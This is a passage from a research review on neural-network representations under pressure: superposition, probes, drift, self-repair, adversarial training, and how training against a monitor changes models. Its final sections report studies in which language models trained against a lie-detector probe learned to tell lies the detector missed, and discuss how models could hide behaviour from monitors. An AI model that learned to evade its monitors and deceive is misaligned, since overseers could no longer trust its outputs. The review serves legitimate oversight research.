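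The amount of superposition depends on the type of decoder used to read the features. Shi and colleagues measure it as the number of features that one decoder of a given type can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. In their example, the ratio is 2 for nonlinear decoders and 0 for linear ones if the required accuracy is above one half. For a toy model with known weights $W$ and $N$ units, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by $N$.

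The gap between decoders persists in larger layers. A single linear map that can read any combination of $k$ active features needs a layer nearly $k^2$ units wide, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs about $k$ units times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring logarithms and constants, reading 100 active features would take about 10,000 units with the linear map and about 100 with the search.

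Superposition can arise without an adversary, though some researchers think it makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), toy models went from representing only some features to representing all of them as they became wider. The width at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Model size and the statistics of the data were enough to explain the change.

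### What the tools show

A probe needs someone to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that looks for features without labels. It approximates each set of activations as a sum

$$h \approx \sum_i s_i d_i,$$

where the directions $d_i$ usually outnumber the units and nearly all the strengths $s_i$ are zero on any one input. Researchers fit it by penalizing both reconstruction errors and nonzero strengths, then inspect the inputs on which each direction is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes how researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.

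The definitions of the five kinds imply different problems for each tool:

| Kind | Linear probe | Ablating one unit | Steering vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | Works well | Little effect | Must move several copies or push one very hard | Tends to merge the copies, so their number is hard to see |
| Spread direction | Works well | Little effect | Works along the writing direction | Can recover the direction |
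| Superposition | May recover only part of a feature | Slightly damages many features | Disturbs overlapping features | Suited to this case, but can split one feature into several |
| Combinatorial code | Can fail completely | Can destroy the information | Effect depends on the other units | May find the parts, or particular cases, without a feature for the whole |
| Moving encoding | Old probes fail and new ones can work | Only the current carriers matter | Old vectors lose their effect | Needs refitting |

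A sparse autoencoder can score well without finding the network's own features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from a random start scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Some features also don't fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. Because training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each active direction, the autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many separate directions, which the researchers then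 had to group. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) calls the result of this fragmentation "a kind of complexity tax" on the interpretation.

Researchers disagree about how to read these shapes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that ordinary one-directional features can produce them when the features tend to be active together. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B behaves more like seven separate states. As they steered an early layer around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding phrases unrelated to time. A steering vector aimed halfway between Monday and Tuesday may therefore not correspond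 to any state the model uses.

Multi-dimensional shapes seem to be common in language models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that much of the structure in one layer of Qwen 3.5 was one-dimensional, but it also found a long tail of more complicated shapes, which researchers commonly miss. An investigator who does notice one could mistake it for a sign that the network has scattered its information to avoid detection.

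### Distributed codes that nobody selected for secrecy

Random sampling is a simple test for spare information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) randomly picked 20 percent of the units in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. A linear probe on those units sorted images into ten categories with an accuracy within 5 percent of a probe on the whole layer. The layer could hold spare copies of the information or spread it along directions that each involve many units, since a random sample would capture either one. Probing single units would help distinguish the two, because each copy should be readable on its own.

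Information theory can measure copies and combinations together. It divides the information two units carry into redundant information, which either unit provides alone; unique information, which only one provides; and synergistic information, which requires both. Two perfect copies of a bit are fully redundant, and an exclusive-or is fully synergistic.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this division to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Across several model families, the middle layers were mostly synergistic and the early and late layers mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered math scores more than disrupting random heads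 did, and disrupting redundant heads lowered them least. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes more generally that synergistic information collapses under targeted damage, while redundant codes degrade gradually.

That fits the one-bit example, but the measurement is coarse. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded only the overall size of each head's output over 100 tokens (words and word fragments) and compared heads in pairs. Their results don't identify any property that a linear probe on all the heads would miss.

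For a combinatorial code, the most direct measure is how much better a nonlinear probe does than a linear one. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to provide a clear case. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes recovered the state of the board poorly from the network's activations, while small nonlinear probes did much better. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes did almost no better than the linear ones, which suggests that they were not just computing the board state themselves.

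Researchers later found a simpler explanation, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Linear probes succeeded when they were trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. A piece's color is the exclusive-or of two simple features, whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. The network represented the board in a simple way, but the original probes were trained to detect this combination.

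Sometimes a linear probe can read the combination as well. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyzes a toy network in which a linear probe can read both a feature and its exclusive-or with another feature, but the weights for the exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large overall. Training usually penalizes large probe weights, so probes tend to read the ordinary feature instead. A code that is combinatorial in one layer may therefore be linearly readable in the next, where the network has already combined the parts.

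Nonlinear probes sometimes detect information that linear probes miss. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts to answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe ranked a success above a failure 64 percent of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so 76 percent of the time. Nobody had trained the model to defeat these probes. Nonlinear probes helped little or not at all at ordinary settings, and they were worse than linear ones at predicting the exact success rate.

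Encodings also move during ordinary training. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) measures this movement by running the same held-out inputs through successive checkpoints and comparing the activations. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, through two trillion tokens of training. He identified the 5 percent of units that responded most to each of 169 Python elements, such as the keyword "for".

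These sets of units were still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 elements. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates some of what comes next, the model's loss at those points stopped improving within the first 4 percent of training. By the end, an average set had kept only 14 percent of its units from that time. Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old set from that of removing random units, but removing the current set did clear damage. The movement wasn't entirely random, since the unit later returned to the same set after 57 percent of departures, compared with 17 percent for similar units outside it.

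Linear probes fitted to the current network could still read the Python elements with a median accuracy above 99 percent at the three trained checkpoints where Wilam used them. But a probe may soon fail if the network keeps training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training. A single linear transformation plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases tested.

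Some encodings move less. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. Probes for a text's authorship transferred between the two versions with little loss when they read the activations at the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The rate of drift evidently varies, so experimenters have to measure it in the model they are studying.

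### Self-repair after ablation

Language models compensate for damage that they never encounter in use, even though compensation for a lost part looks most like a defense, as it does in plant immunity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer of attention heads with its output on a different prompt, then measured how the later layers changed.

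Compensation was strongest after damage to the middle layers, when changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score for the model's preferred next word. Often another attention layer contributed more than before, and late layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. For damage at layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in how the later layers changed.

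Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause, but this model was trained without any form of it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

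$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and a head's direct effect is what it adds to that score without going through other parts. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair, or the amount other parts make up, is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed.

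Perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, which produces self-repair without any backup.

Real backups can be hard to find. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three attention heads produce much of this preference for "Mary". With them intact, Mary's score exceeds John's by 2.57, and removing them reduces the gap by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

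Gong and colleagues also prove that some tests can't detect a completely dormant backup. If the backup contributes nothing while the main heads work, its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all match those of an irrelevant part. Their method first removes the main heads, then looks for parts that become more important. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

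Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait to be switched on. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and changed the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent and at $-1$ it is reversed. A later component's contribution to the verdict followed a nearly straight line:

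$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main signal even in the undamaged model, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like a repair. A dormant backup's output would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough to trigger it.

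The late layers that McGrath and colleagues saw lowering the preferred word's score fit this account well. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test were also counterweights. But they chose the components for the truth task because the weights linked them to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The distinction matters because an investigator can detect a counterweight before any damage. In this study, the match between a component's input weights and the main signal predicted the size of its slope fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

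Self-repair can also increase as training continues. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of sentence increased self-repair for the one head examined in detail. A monitored model could therefore show more self-repair than its own earlier checkpoint for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

### What would count as an effect of monitoring

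Spread-out codes, drift and self-repair all occur without a monitor, so experiments should compare networks that differ only in whether the monitor's output is used in training. The networks should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data for the same number of steps, with several random seeds per group. Because any extra term in the loss will change the activations somewhat, another group should receive an equally large penalty from a probe for an unrelated property.

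Researchers would then need to fit new probes to every network and not just reuse the one from training. For the monitored property, the results could look like this:

| Probe from training | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The encoding moved, or training suppressed only the direction the old probe reads |
| Fails | Fails | Works | A combinatorial code or superposition that needs a nonlinear decoder |
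| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or its code is too complicated for either probe |

Drift alone can produce the top row, so monitoring is the cause only to the extent that the old probe fails more often or sooner than it does in the unmonitored networks. For the middle row, the gap between the nonlinear and linear probes has to be wider than in the comparison networks. If $A$ is a probe's accuracy, the effect of monitoring is

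$$(A_{\text{nonlinear}}-A_{\text{linear}})_{\text{monitored}}-(A_{\text{nonlinear}}-A_{\text{linear}})_{\text{unmonitored}}.$$

The Othello case is a reason to try other definitions of the property before deciding that the network encodes it nonlinearly. Running the same nonlinear probe on an untrained network would also show how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what the network learned.

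The bottom row requires a test of behavior. If the network can still do something that depends on the information, such as cheat on exactly the tasks where cheating is advantageous, the information must be present in some form. If it can't, training may have removed the behavior itself.

A wider gap would be more convincing if it grew with the weight of the monitor's score in the loss and appeared mainly for the monitored property. If every property became harder to read, the penalty might simply have disrupted training. Claims about self-repair need the same controls and ablations of groups of components.

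## What adversarial inputs and internal damage do to representations

Researchers have run similar comparisons for two other pressures, both closer to parasite interference than a probe is. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to cause errors. The other is internal damage, such as dropout or random noise. If interference drives networks toward distributed codes that are hard to read, networks trained under these pressures should develop such codes.

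### Training against an attacker

For an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$, adversarial training looks for the weights $w$ that achieve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. In practice, the attack takes a few gradient steps on the input, training updates the weights by one step, and a new attack begins against the new weights. This is a small arms race, but unlike a parasite lineage, the attacker has the advantage of full access to the network and the handicap of starting afresh each round.

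*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where this pressure favors the less distributed code. A classifier has to distinguish two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. One strong cue equals the correct label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many weak cues averages $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak cues and $\eta=0.03$, each weak cue is nearly useless alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time.

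An attacker who can shift every cue by $2\eta$, or 0.06, reverses the average of the weak cues but barely changes the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on attacked ones applies to every classifier. One that is wrong on 1 percent of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19 percent of attacked ones.

The same example gives different answers for other kinds of interference:

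| What happens to the cues | Accuracy when averaging the weak cues | Accuracy when using the strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9 percent | 95 percent |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 on every cue | 99.9 percent | 95 percent |
| A random half of the cues disappear | 98.3 percent | 72.5 percent |
| An attacker silences any one cue | 99.9 percent | 50 percent |
| An attacker shifts every cue by 0.06 | 0.1 percent | 95 percent |

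Averaging, the distributed strategy, fails only in the last row. Salathé and Soyer's simulated parasites each silenced one protein completely, which corresponds to the second-to-last row, while adversarial training on images corresponds to the last. These two pressures favor opposite designs, so a robust image classifier with a simple code would not contradict the simulations.

### Early results from vision

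Robust image classifiers were easier for people to understand, at least in some ways. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated images and altered the first until it produced nearly the same activations in a network's next-to-last layer as the second. The altered image came to resemble the second when they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but still looked like the first when they used an ordinary one. When they altered an image to activate one unit as strongly as possible, recognizable features appeared with the robust network, while the ordinary one usually yielded patterns that meant nothing to people.

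Tsipras and colleagues had found something similar by mapping which pixels most affected the loss. The maps followed edges and other visible features in robust networks and looked like noise in ordinary ones.

Both groups attribute this to the choice of attack. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too will rely on features more like the ones people use. An attacker allowed to make different changes might not have this effect. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes experiments in which training against a weak attacker gave networks little or no robustness but still produced the more meaningful pixel maps, and others in which random noise produced them.

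These experiments tested whether people could recognize what a network responds to. They did not measure how many features it stores or how many units share each function, which matter more for the biological prediction.

### Attacks through overlapping features

Superposition, which packs more features into a layer than it has dimensions, may explain part of why adversarial inputs work. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. Suppose a layer holds features with strengths $a_i$ along directions $v_i$ of length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$ gives

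$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, an attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically add or subtract only about 0.05. An attacker can choose an input whose changes all push the reading the same way, which rarely happens with ordinary inputs.

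*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested this in toy classifiers that had to compress evidence about several classes into a narrow layer. The attacks an optimizer found matched the best attack predicted from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network put the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

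Superposition was therefore enough to make these classifiers vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the only cause. In image classifiers with ten classes and a two-dimensional layer before the output, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. When that layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded.

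These experiments also bear on Del Giudice's proposal that individuals might protect themselves by using different signaling codes. When the training data did little to constrain how the toy networks arranged their features, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and an attack on one worked on another only 5 percent of the time. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98 percent of the time. Image classifiers trained from different random starts also had similar overlaps between features, so developers probably can't rely on random variation to protect them.

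### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If overlap between features makes a network vulnerable, training against attacks might remove that overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they examined most closely, the robust one had about half as much overlap. The remaining features kept a very similar arrangement, so training removed features from the existing code rather than creating a new kind of code.

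Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust networks stop representing fragile features. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four sparsity levels he tried, adversarial training made the network drop all 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones. An ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

However, the experiment's setup makes this outcome almost unavoidable. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, that budget was several times the largest value any weak feature could take. Dropping the weak features also automatically lowers the measure of superposition, because the measure adds up the weight given to every feature. The result still illustrates that a network can become simpler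 by losing information.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of features in real networks by fitting a sparse autoencoder and calculating

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Eight equally active features give $F=8$, while eight features of which one is responsible for nearly all the activation give a value close to 1.

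Adversarial training as much as doubled $F$ on two-class image tasks but lowered it by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small images, early layers lost up to half their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the usual width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. The paper's explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one with too little capacity has to prune features.

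This explains the toy results, since 100 features in 20 units leave little room. It fits less well with Gorton and Lewis's experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the network more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. That network may have been short of room because it had far more categories to distinguish. But reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and it could also fall because the activations vary along fewer directions, regardless of how many features the network stores.

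### A language model trained under attack

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports the most direct test in a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, either normally or with attacks on the numbers that represent each input token. All versions started from the same checkpoint and received the same text in the same order.

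He then studied how the models complete sentences like one where John gives Mary a drink. The main robust version got 99.4 percent of these right, and the ordinary version got 99.6 percent. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust version's activations with 2.65 percent less error than the ordinary version's. At the relevant words, 1,196 features were active for the robust version, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary one. The robust version's activations also varied along fewer directions, which is the alternative explanation for Gorton and Lewis's result.

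A computation can use fewer features without being simpler, so Elimadi also measured circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the model's 32,491 connections that can reproduce a behavior when every other connection carries values from a prompt with the names swapped.

| Share of the behavior reproduced | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 512 connections | 1,000 connections |
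| 85 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90 percent | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 percent | 16,000 | 2,000 |

These are the first sizes on a coarse grid that reached each level, so small differences mean little. But the difference at 95 percent is large, since an investigator would have to keep about half of the ordinary version's connections and only about 6 percent of the robust one's. Much of the ordinary version's behavior seems to depend on a great many small contributions, somewhat like the classifier that averages weak cues. Five other versions trained under attack also needed only 2,000 connections at that level, as did a robust version trained on different text, whose ordinary counterpart needed 8,000.

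Training against attacks made this language model's computation less distributed and easier to isolate. But there was only one ordinary version for each body of text, and no version was trained with random changes as large as the attacks, so noise alone might have the same effect. On a second task, comparing years, the robust version's score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, so the simplicity may have come with some loss of ability. GPT-2 Small is also tiny by current standards. Larger models have more room for defensive features, but they learn more from their training data, so it isn't obvious which way the effect would go.

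### Attacks on internal signals

Some researchers attack a model's activations directly during training, which is closer to what a parasite does. Several have studied refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that after such training, two directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how Llama 2 7B's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. In versions trained normally or with attacks on the input, the top two accounted for about half. The researchers had expected attacks on activations to spread out the representation of refusal.

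*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different kind of pressure. The method finds the directions a model already uses for refusal, removes all of them during further training, and repeats the process, so the model can keep refusing only if it develops another direction. This is much closer to Salathé and Soyer's parasites, because it completely removes a specific part while training still requires the same output. The method is meant to produce independent backups.

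Training data can have similar effects without any attack. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links concentrated refusal representations to training examples with repetitive openings, and finds evidence in a small model that more varied openings spread the representations out. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) likewise attributes a more distributed refusal signal to training on longer refusals. A fair test of attacks therefore has to use the same refusal text in every group.

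### Dropout, noise and spare copies

Dropout makes spare copies useful to a network, but each extra copy adds less reliability than the last. In Pope's example, three copies give 99.9 percent reliability at a dropout rate of 10 percent, and a fourth would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. At a dropout rate of 50 percent, the same reliability takes ten copies.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies of its information as it needs to withstand the dropout rate used in training. The network may still depend heavily on a few directions when more than that fraction is removed. Batch normalization, which rescales activations using the other examples in a training batch, seemed to make image classifiers less dependent on single directions, even though it doesn't silence units as dropout does.

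A network can also tolerate the loss of a unit without storing exact copies. Suppose three units store $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1+f_2$. Any two of them are enough to recover both features, whereas keeping a spare copy of each feature would take four units. The third unit responds to both features, but a linear probe can still read each one.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) calculates how much such error correction could help. If each of $N$ layers silences a fraction $D$ of its units, a code without redundancy keeps about $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity, while one that corrects errors at every layer keeps about $1-D$. With ten layers and a dropout rate of 10 percent, the first keeps about 35 percent and the second about 90 percent. Random damage could therefore favor units that respond to several features, even without an adversary. *Towards Uncovering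 How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof that random starting weights can also produce such units when a network has more units than features.

Measurements are consistent with redundancy but don't confirm it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half in small networks, with the sharpest drop in the narrowest ones. Redundant coding would explain this, because protecting each feature with more units leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have failed to learn some of the missing features.

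This is consistent with Salathé and Soyer's simulations, even though random mutation in them produced almost no tolerance to losing a protein. A mutation that deletes a protein affects only the occasional descendant, so tolerance rarely makes a difference to a lineage. Dropout, by contrast, damages the network at every training step and scores it while it is damaged. In that respect it is more like the drug in the simulations, which did produce robustness.

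An adversary may mainly affect what kind of backup evolves. Identical copies did not help against the simulated parasites, but they work well against dropout, which silences each unit independently. Removing a whole direction from a network's activations resembles a parasite's attack, because it removes every copy that lies along that direction at once. To test this, researchers could train two groups of networks from the same checkpoint, one with random units silenced and the other with the most important direction repeatedly removed, adjusting the two treatments to do equal damage at the start. If the analogy holds, the first group should survive the loss of random units but not of the most important direction, and the second should survive both better than an untreated network.

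### When attack makes a network easier to read

Attack seems most likely to simplify a network when the attacker can make small changes to everything at once and the network has little spare capacity. The network's easiest response is then to stop using weak features, which leaves fewer features to find and, in GPT-2 Small, a smaller circuit to trace. Restricting the attacker to changes that people ignore should also make the surviving features more recognizable. None of this helps an investigator who is looking for a discarded feature.

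Attack seems more likely to complicate a network when it removes particular parts completely, the network has room for backups, and the network is still trained to produce the same output. An investigator who removes one part at a time could then be misled, as biologists were when they studied single knockouts in *Arabidopsis*. Extra capacity can also complicate a network attacked with adversarial inputs, as it did in the deep layers of the ResNet-18.

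All these experiments trained networks to produce the right output under interference. The loss did not penalize readable activations, so networks were free to respond by simplifying their representations. Adding a monitor's score to the loss introduces such a penalty.

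## What changes when a monitor's verdict enters training

When developers train a model to avoid a monitor's alarms, the alarms usually become rarer, and this can happen for three reasons. The model may stop doing what the monitor is meant to detect. The behavior may continue while the text or activations that the monitor reads change. Or the monitor may stop measuring the behavior, so that neither a high nor a low score means much. To tell these apart, researchers need a check on behavior that doesn't depend on the monitor and a test of whether the monitor still works on the trained model.

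The biological prediction applies when the behavior remains but the signal changes. A lower monitor score alone wouldn't confirm the prediction, because a small local change can be enough to stop a monitor from flagging the behavior.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied language models that had a reason to lie and a detector that might catch them. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful response and one that contradicts facts the model has. In one conversation, a log shows that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

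The detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. A truthful response had a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed had 2, and a lie that it caught had −1. The chance that the raters preferred the lie was

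$$P=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}},$$

which is 73 percent for a missed lie and 12 percent for a caught one. (The paper gives 5 percent for a caught lie, which doesn't match its formula.)

If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, the average lie earns $2-3t$. When $t$ is above one third, this is less than the truth earns, so a model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch should be honest even with a mediocre detector.

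Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, a second model trained on the raters' choices scores them, and training reinforces the best. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of responses without generating its own.

| Model | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Responses that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
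| Original Llama 3.1 8B | Not applicable | 22 percent |
| GRPO, sensitive detector | 95 percent | 8 percent |
| GRPO, weak detector | 57 percent | 93 percent |
| DPO | 82 percent | 15 percent |

The figures for trained models come from 100 prompts each, and the language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. The difference between 8 and 15 percent therefore means little, but the one between 8 and 93 percent is far too large to come from judging errors. Training with GRPO and a detector that caught less than about 70 percent of lies mostly taught the models to tell lies the detector missed.

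Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies, when training used fixed pairs, and when there was a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. Fixed pairs probably helped because the model could not discover evasion by trial and error.

An accurate detector helped partly by leaving few missed lies to learn from. Among 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 95 percent misses only 3,000. With a detector that caught 88 percent of lies, Cundy and Gleave's scoring model recognized only about 35 percent of the missed ones, even when it was trained on the exact rewards. Models trained with this better-informed scoring model needed a more accurate detector before they became honest. Some of the honesty therefore depended on the scoring model being bad at finding missed lies, and a more capable one might find them.

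Training subtracts a penalty, $\beta D$, from the reward, where $D$ measures how far the model's response probabilities have shifted from the starting model's and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, raising $\beta$ brought the rate of lying toward zero. The starting model, which Cundy and Gleave had already tuned on the preferred responses, rarely lied. So in this case the penalty mainly preserved existing honesty, and it would not protect against lying in a model that started out deceptive.

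False alarms matter too. In the main experiment, a reliable human reviewer checks every flagged response, so truthful responses that set off the detector aren't penalized. In preliminary runs without that check, lying became more common again when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies. Detectors that sensitive also flag many truthful responses, and penalizing those adds information to the training signal that is about the detector and unrelated to honesty.

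### What the lie detector read

The detector's labels came from the activations of the original Llama, not those of the model in training. If $w_0$ stands for the original weights and $y$ for a response, the reading was

$$M\big(a_{w_0}(y)\big),$$

which depends on the text $y$ but not on the trained model's weights $w$. Two models that write the same text would earn the same reward, however differently they encode it. Training could therefore favor different wording, but it put no direct pressure on the model to hide anything in its activations.

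The text also seems to have changed only about enough to evade the detector. Nearly all the responses from the model trained with the weak detector scored below that detector's alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would still have caught many of the lies, though with more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave also ran the original probe on the activations of three trained models and plotted the scores. They didn't fit new probes to those models or study how the encoding of deception had changed.

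### Probes that reward corrections

Language models often state false claims as facts, which researchers call hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct such claims. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answer and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model can keep it, retract it or correct it. A second pair of probes then scores the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses that score as part of the reward.

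Prasad and colleagues trained the probes to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search. Scoring with probes was about 90 times cheaper than Gemini's searches, so developers have a strong reason to use probes this way.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. It made an average of about 15.8 false claims per answer, down from 17.5, while the total number of claims stayed about the same. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent.

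Gemini judged these results, so they don't depend on the probes' own scores. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so the two could make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such errors.

One side effect of training was clearly bad. When the monitoring probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model left it intact about 37 percent of the time. The trained model almost never did, although it was better at repairing false claims.

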